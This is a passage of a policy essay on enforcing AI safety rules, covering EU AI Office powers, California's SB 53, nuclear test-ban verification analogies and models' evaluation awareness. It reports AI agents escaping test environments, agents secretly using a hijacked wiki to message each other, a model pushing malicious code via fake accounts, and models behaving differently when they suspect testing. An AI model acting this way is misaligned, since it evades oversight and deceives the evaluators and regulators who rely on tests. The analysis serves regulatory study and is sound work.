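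*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) proposes building such tests into emergency planning. Chinese emergency management has four phases: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. A company's safety framework would belong to preparation, because it sets thresholds and safeguards in advance, and regular capability tests would belong to monitoring. If a test showed that a model could give expert help with a pathogen, for instance, health officials could check their stocks of vaccines and diagnostic kits before anyone misused the model.

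China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and official guidelines divide AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But the assessments that companies must pass before releasing a model mostly concern content and ordinary security. Seventeen leading companies promised in 2024 to test their models for safety, yet a survey of 13 Chinese developers found that only three had published results. Zhang and colleagues therefore want regulators to require both catastrophic-risk tests and safety frameworks.

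Chinese regulators have shown that they can respond quickly to a problem smaller than a model that has escaped its developer's control. Early in 2026, they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies because of data security concerns. Telling state-controlled offices to stop using a program is much easier than containing an escaped model.

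The proposal offers more on prevention than on response. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. For response, they list measures such as suspending access to a dangerous model and having data centres cut off its computing power, and they recommend regular exercises for the people who would carry them out. Early warning also depends on the quality of the tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

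California could try a version of this without a new law. Large developers already have to send Cal OES regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The office, which already plans for disasters, could use these summaries to decide which emergencies to rehearse. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, says California will also have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least begun to hire people who know the subject.

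### How the EU can escalate

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers than Cal OES. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Suppose the office suspects that a developer can't keep its models inside their test environments. Mondaq describes the steps it could take:

1. It sends a request for information, which has to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
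2. If the answer isn't good enough, it evaluates the model itself.
3. If it finds a problem, it requires the developer to correct it.
4. In serious cases, it restricts the model's availability in the EU.

The Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, without first ordering a withdrawal or recall. Ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation can each lead to a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted less than two weeks before enforcement began, sets out the procedure for such cases.

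Businesses that build on someone else's model can also bring information to the office by complaining about the model's developer, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The office has also filled the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser.

### The first requests

Sources disagree about when the office first used these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, quotes the title on the requests, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

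One set of requests concerned safety: how companies secure their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how companies monitor their use after release. The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and links the requests to the July incidents. The office had apparently found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

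Whether the AI Act covers the July incidents is still in dispute. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and notes that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The Code of Practice gives its signatories two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to people, property or the environment. But these duties begin when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face case was a research prototype it never meant to release. The argument that the duties don't apply is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, if that model was already on sale in the EU.

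The Commission has received at least one formal report, about a different incident. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages to communicate with one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed receiving the report but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". Reuters, cited by TNW, reported that the company's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before they said anything publicly.

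A Commission spokesperson said in September that it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test those models itself, which it will need to move from requests to evaluations. By early December it had apparently announced no finding, corrective order or fine over the July incidents.

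### What the laws have delivered

California's legislature justified SB 53 partly by the need to tell public authorities promptly about emerging risks. In the law's first year, the state learned of the most striking AI incidents from company announcements. Cal OES may have received other reports that it has to keep confidential, and the Attorney General's investigation may still produce results. The Act also gave OpenAI's critics a specific definition to attack, and OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law. But the reporting duty has so far done little to alert officials to unexpected dangers.

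The EU promised binding oversight, and so far its AI Office has issued binding requests for information. It did so within a month of getting its powers, with about 40 people working on frontier models. California did less about the same incidents. The AI Office has not yet shown that it can judge the answers it receives.

A lack of fines doesn't prove that enforcement is weak. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators get the best results by starting with persuasion and moving to harsher measures only when it fails. Companies cooperate early because they know those measures could follow. If this works perfectly, the regulator never fines anyone. The EU's second set of requests fits this pattern because it went to companies that had stayed out of the informal talks. Mätzler also describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

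For this to work, companies have to take the final penalty seriously. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. A 5% chance of paying it is an expected cost of €30 million. The same chance of paying California's maximum penalty for one violation is an expected cost of $50,000, less than a careful internal investigation would cost. Bad publicity and the Attorney General's powers under other laws may deter companies more than SB 53's own penalty. The Commission has shown that it will impose large fines under other digital laws, including €890 million on Google in July.

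An absence of fines can also mean that nobody is checking for violations, as happened with New York City's hiring law. If officials are enforcing a law without fines, companies should change their behavior after officials contact them. Anyone can count how many of the roughly 30 companies that received the EU's copyright requests go on to publish a summary of their training data. The companies' answers about safety are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the Commission's questions made any model safer unless it discloses at least what the companies changed.

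## Technical research that makes rules enforceable

The AI Office can demand answers from a developer, but to enforce a rule it also needs a way to check whether those answers are true. For some rules, no such method exists yet. If a government banned training runs above a certain size, for example, it would have to rely largely on developers to report their own violations.

### Rules that assumed the tools existed

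*Position*, a 2024 paper by Anka Reuel, Lisa Soder and two colleagues, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with what researchers could do at the time. Many of the documents depended on methods that were immature or didn't exist. The AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Many risks had no evaluation, and researchers weren't sure the existing evaluations measured the right thing.

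Reuel and her colleagues found other gaps. Outsiders couldn't verify whether a company was training a large model. Developers had no reliable way to stop a model from revealing personal data it had learned in training, and users could get around safeguards. Governments also lacked people to work on these problems. In figures from 2017, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States took government jobs, while over 65% went to companies.

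Some of these gaps have since narrowed. By December 2025, British officials had spent two years testing leading models in areas such as hacking, biology, chemistry and autonomous behaviour, according to the UK government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025). Safeguards have also improved. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. UK AISI now has over 100 technical staff. It had already shared a testing toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it released more of its evaluation software for others to use.

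There is less sign of progress on training compute. Reuel and colleagues mentioned proposals for chips that would limit or report the number of operations they perform, but the laws in California and the EU still depend on developers to calculate their own totals.

### How seismology caught up with the test ban

In 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect an atmospheric test by its radioactive debris. But an underground explosion mostly produces vibrations, which can look like those from any of the thousands of small earthquakes that happen every year.

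Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and designed a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it could identify most underground explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. But they had data from only one fully contained underground test. American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than expected, which suggested that the network would reliably identify only explosions of around 20 kilotons or more. American scientists also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity.

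The US government responded by paying for research. In May 1960, President Eisenhower announced an expansion of Vela Uniform, a programme for detecting underground explosions. According to Charles Bates's 1961 article *Vela Uniform*, the programme aimed for a marked improvement within two years.

The programme put standard seismometers in about 120 stations around the world, so that scientists could compare records from different places. Scientists also got better at telling explosions from earthquakes. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, often many kilometres down, while a bomb pushes rock outwards from a shallow point. An earthquake therefore usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion whose waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong. Comparing the two kinds of wave separates most explosions from earthquakes, though this is harder for small events.

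Vela Uniform also tested the suspected way of cheating. In 1964 it exploded a 5.3-kiloton device in a Mississippi salt dome, and two years later it exploded a much smaller one in the resulting cavity. The cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, which gave negotiators a measured estimate of what a cheater might hide. Cheating was therefore possible, but it required a large cavity and was practical mainly for small bombs.

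Better seismology was not enough to produce a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground, partly because they couldn't agree on how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States wanted seven visits and the Soviet Union offered two or three. In 1982 the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in *Scientific American* that existing methods could verify a ban on all but very small explosions. Governments didn't adopt a complete ban until 1996, after the Cold War had ended.

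The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, along with sensors for sound and radioactive material. Stations in the network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton. Even so, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Research gave governments a way to check a test ban, but they still had to want to stop testing, let inspectors in and persuade their legislatures to ratify.

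### Watching the factory gate

In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and would continue to make a permitted one, the SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar. American inspectors had to confirm that no SS-20s were leaving the factory, but they had to do so without learning everything else about what it made.

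Inspectors did this from outside by patrolling the perimeter, measuring vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and later X-raying part of a missile inside its canister. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. In a 2020 case study of the treaty for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Henrietta Toivanen concludes that this equipment wouldn't have been ready in time if researchers hadn't started before the diplomats needed it.

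Here too, the equipment was useful only because Mikhail Gorbachev made the political decision to accept inspections on Soviet territory, which earlier leaders had refused. Factory monitoring ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

Vela Uniform was expanded after negotiators discovered what they couldn't check, and the ban on underground tests took decades longer. The missile researchers anticipated the need, which saved time, but their work could easily have been wasted if the two governments had never agreed.

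### Commissioning research for AI rules

Some people in AI safety want a permanent organisation to do this kind of work for AI. It would ask officials what they would regulate if they could check compliance, commission the research, and give the officials a method they could write into a rule.

If officials wanted to cap training compute, researchers could find out before anyone drafts a bill whether chips can count operations reliably, how a company might tamper with the count and what the system would cost. Officials would then either have a method with a known error rate or know that no method works yet.

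One reply is that officials can already commission whatever they need. The EU AI Office asked outside organisations to produce the evaluations and benchmarks required to enforce the AI Act, and many formed consortia and applied. UK AISI announced the first 60 research projects of its Alignment Project in February 2026, with total funding of £27 million. On this view, the main problem is that too few officials understand the danger well enough to ask, which is again the dispute over political will.

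The EU has shown that officials can commission research, but it started late. The AI Office was asking for enforcement tools after the law had passed, and some research that would have helped with the Code of Practice, including better risk models, didn't arrive in time. The British projects are about alignment in general, so many of them may never produce a way to check a particular rule.

A permanent organisation would help most where a rule already has political support but no method of enforcement. It would achieve little if it misjudged what officials want or chose a question that researchers can't answer. In Britain, giving the job to UK AISI would probably be cheaper, since it already advises ministers and does its own research.

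### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is a good candidate for commissioned research. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that many policies depend on reliable tests. A test result is useful to a regulator only if the model behaves much the same way when real people use it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it is in real use. Testers accidentally leave clues, such as contradictory tool responses, invented data, or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke a particular reaction, and stronger models are better at detecting them.

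UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation might, for instance, give the model a chance to break a rule.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested, reject it and carry on as usual, so the figure doesn't mean that the model misled its testers 96% of the time. Its suspicions would also be uninformative if they were just as common in real use, but a study of six OpenAI models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen suggests that they are less common there. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) says the study compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being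 tested far more often in the safety test.

Other published figures measure different things. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* collects some of the early ones, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives one for a more recent model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by the blogger cheema (2026), includes a figure for Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic's report.

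| Model | What the testers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model said it was in a test | 10% to 15%, up from 1% to 3% in earlier models | *Where we are on evaluation awareness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Signs inside the model that awareness of a test affected a choice | 43% | cheema |
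| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% | UK AISI |
| Six OpenAI models | The model mentioned being tested in its reasoning | 57% to 84% in the test, 5% to 24% in real use | Infobae |

These figures don't form a trend, because the tests and definitions differ. The two figures for Mythos 5.2 show how much the definition matters. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

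### What a passed test is worth

A rule might allow a model to take unauthorised actions in no more than 1% of tasks. A model that takes them in 10% of tasks in real use could still pass if it recognised the test in 96% of runs and behaved perfectly in those. Out of 1,000 test runs, it would fail to recognise 40 and misbehave in about 10% of them, or four runs, giving a measured rate of 0.4%.

If the testers looked only at the 40 runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, they could not estimate the failure rate precisely. Four failures in 40 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%, and getting 1,000 runs without suspicion would take 25,000 attempts. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently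 than researchers believe.

This example assumes the worst, that suspicion always leads to perfect behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings and found that, contrary to the usual fear, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 23% of the time, probably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. According to Infobae, the researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and studied few models.

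A regulator could therefore clear a dangerous model, or penalise a developer for behaviour that is rare outside the test. The penalised developer would have a good argument on appeal, but nobody would appeal a decision to clear a dangerous model.

Worrying test results are still useful. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. They found that Mythos 5's reasons for thinking so were often invalid. High scores on tests of dangerous abilities are also fairly convincing, provided the model didn't find the answers online, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. The problem is mainly with reassuring results, which a developer needs to release a model.

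Experts can also disagree about why results improve. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. If a law required Anthropic to reduce this kind of misbehaviour, the same results could be used to argue either that it had complied or that it hadn't. Anthropic has some evidence that training explains the improvement, but it concedes that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe.

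### What researchers could give the regulator

The obvious fix is to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. The four models they studied could barely tell the test from real use, but that was in April, with models older than Mythos 5.2. According to OpenAI, a test that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even a test that replays real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

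Another approach is to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside testers to be able to examine models' internal workings and alter them during a test. Testers could then try to suppress the model's sense of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo warns that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify developers' safety claims about loss of control. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem. Internal access may not be a complete solution, but it produced the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2, so it already provides some information that a written answer can't.

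*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends preserving models' readable reasoning, since much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading it. There may be little time to do this, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

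Regulators could also rely less on tests before release. The Institute for Security and Technology wants more weight placed on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and regularly renewing a developer's permission. Tests for the most dangerous abilities would still have to happen before release, because discovering those abilities in live use would be too late.

A commissioned study could turn these ideas into a usable rule. For a given kind of behaviour, researchers could repeat Hsu and Arnesen's comparison on each new model and estimate how far the test result differs from real use. The law could then require developers to report the test result and the estimated difference, and allow only a limited release until there is enough real use to compare. Officials would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and researchers would have to determine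 how many cases the comparison needs.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

For that study, the regulator would need the developer's records of real use. Private companies hold those records, along with the frontier models and most of the expertise on them. Governments, by contrast, built nuclear weapons themselves and employed many of the people who understood them, so officials could direct the research and see the results. A government can pay a university to design a better test for AI models, but the university may need the company's consent to run it on the newest model.

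Seismic waves also cross borders, so American stations outside the Soviet Union could record a Soviet explosion without Moscow's approval. Outsiders have no similar signal of how an unreleased model behaves. The missile treaty is a closer match because inspectors could stand at the factory gate only by agreement. A rough equivalent would be placing auditors inside AI laboratories, which Governor Newsom asked California's officials to study.

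The bigger difference between seismology and AI testing is how long a method lasts. Countries tried to hide nuclear explosions from seismologists, but the physics of rock stayed the same, so measurements from the 1960s were still useful when diplomats finished the test ban treaty in 1996. An AI test can be out of date within a year of the next model's release, and legislation often takes longer than that. A government that commissions a test should therefore pay the researchers to keep replacing it, and write the law so that an agency can adopt the new version without another vote.
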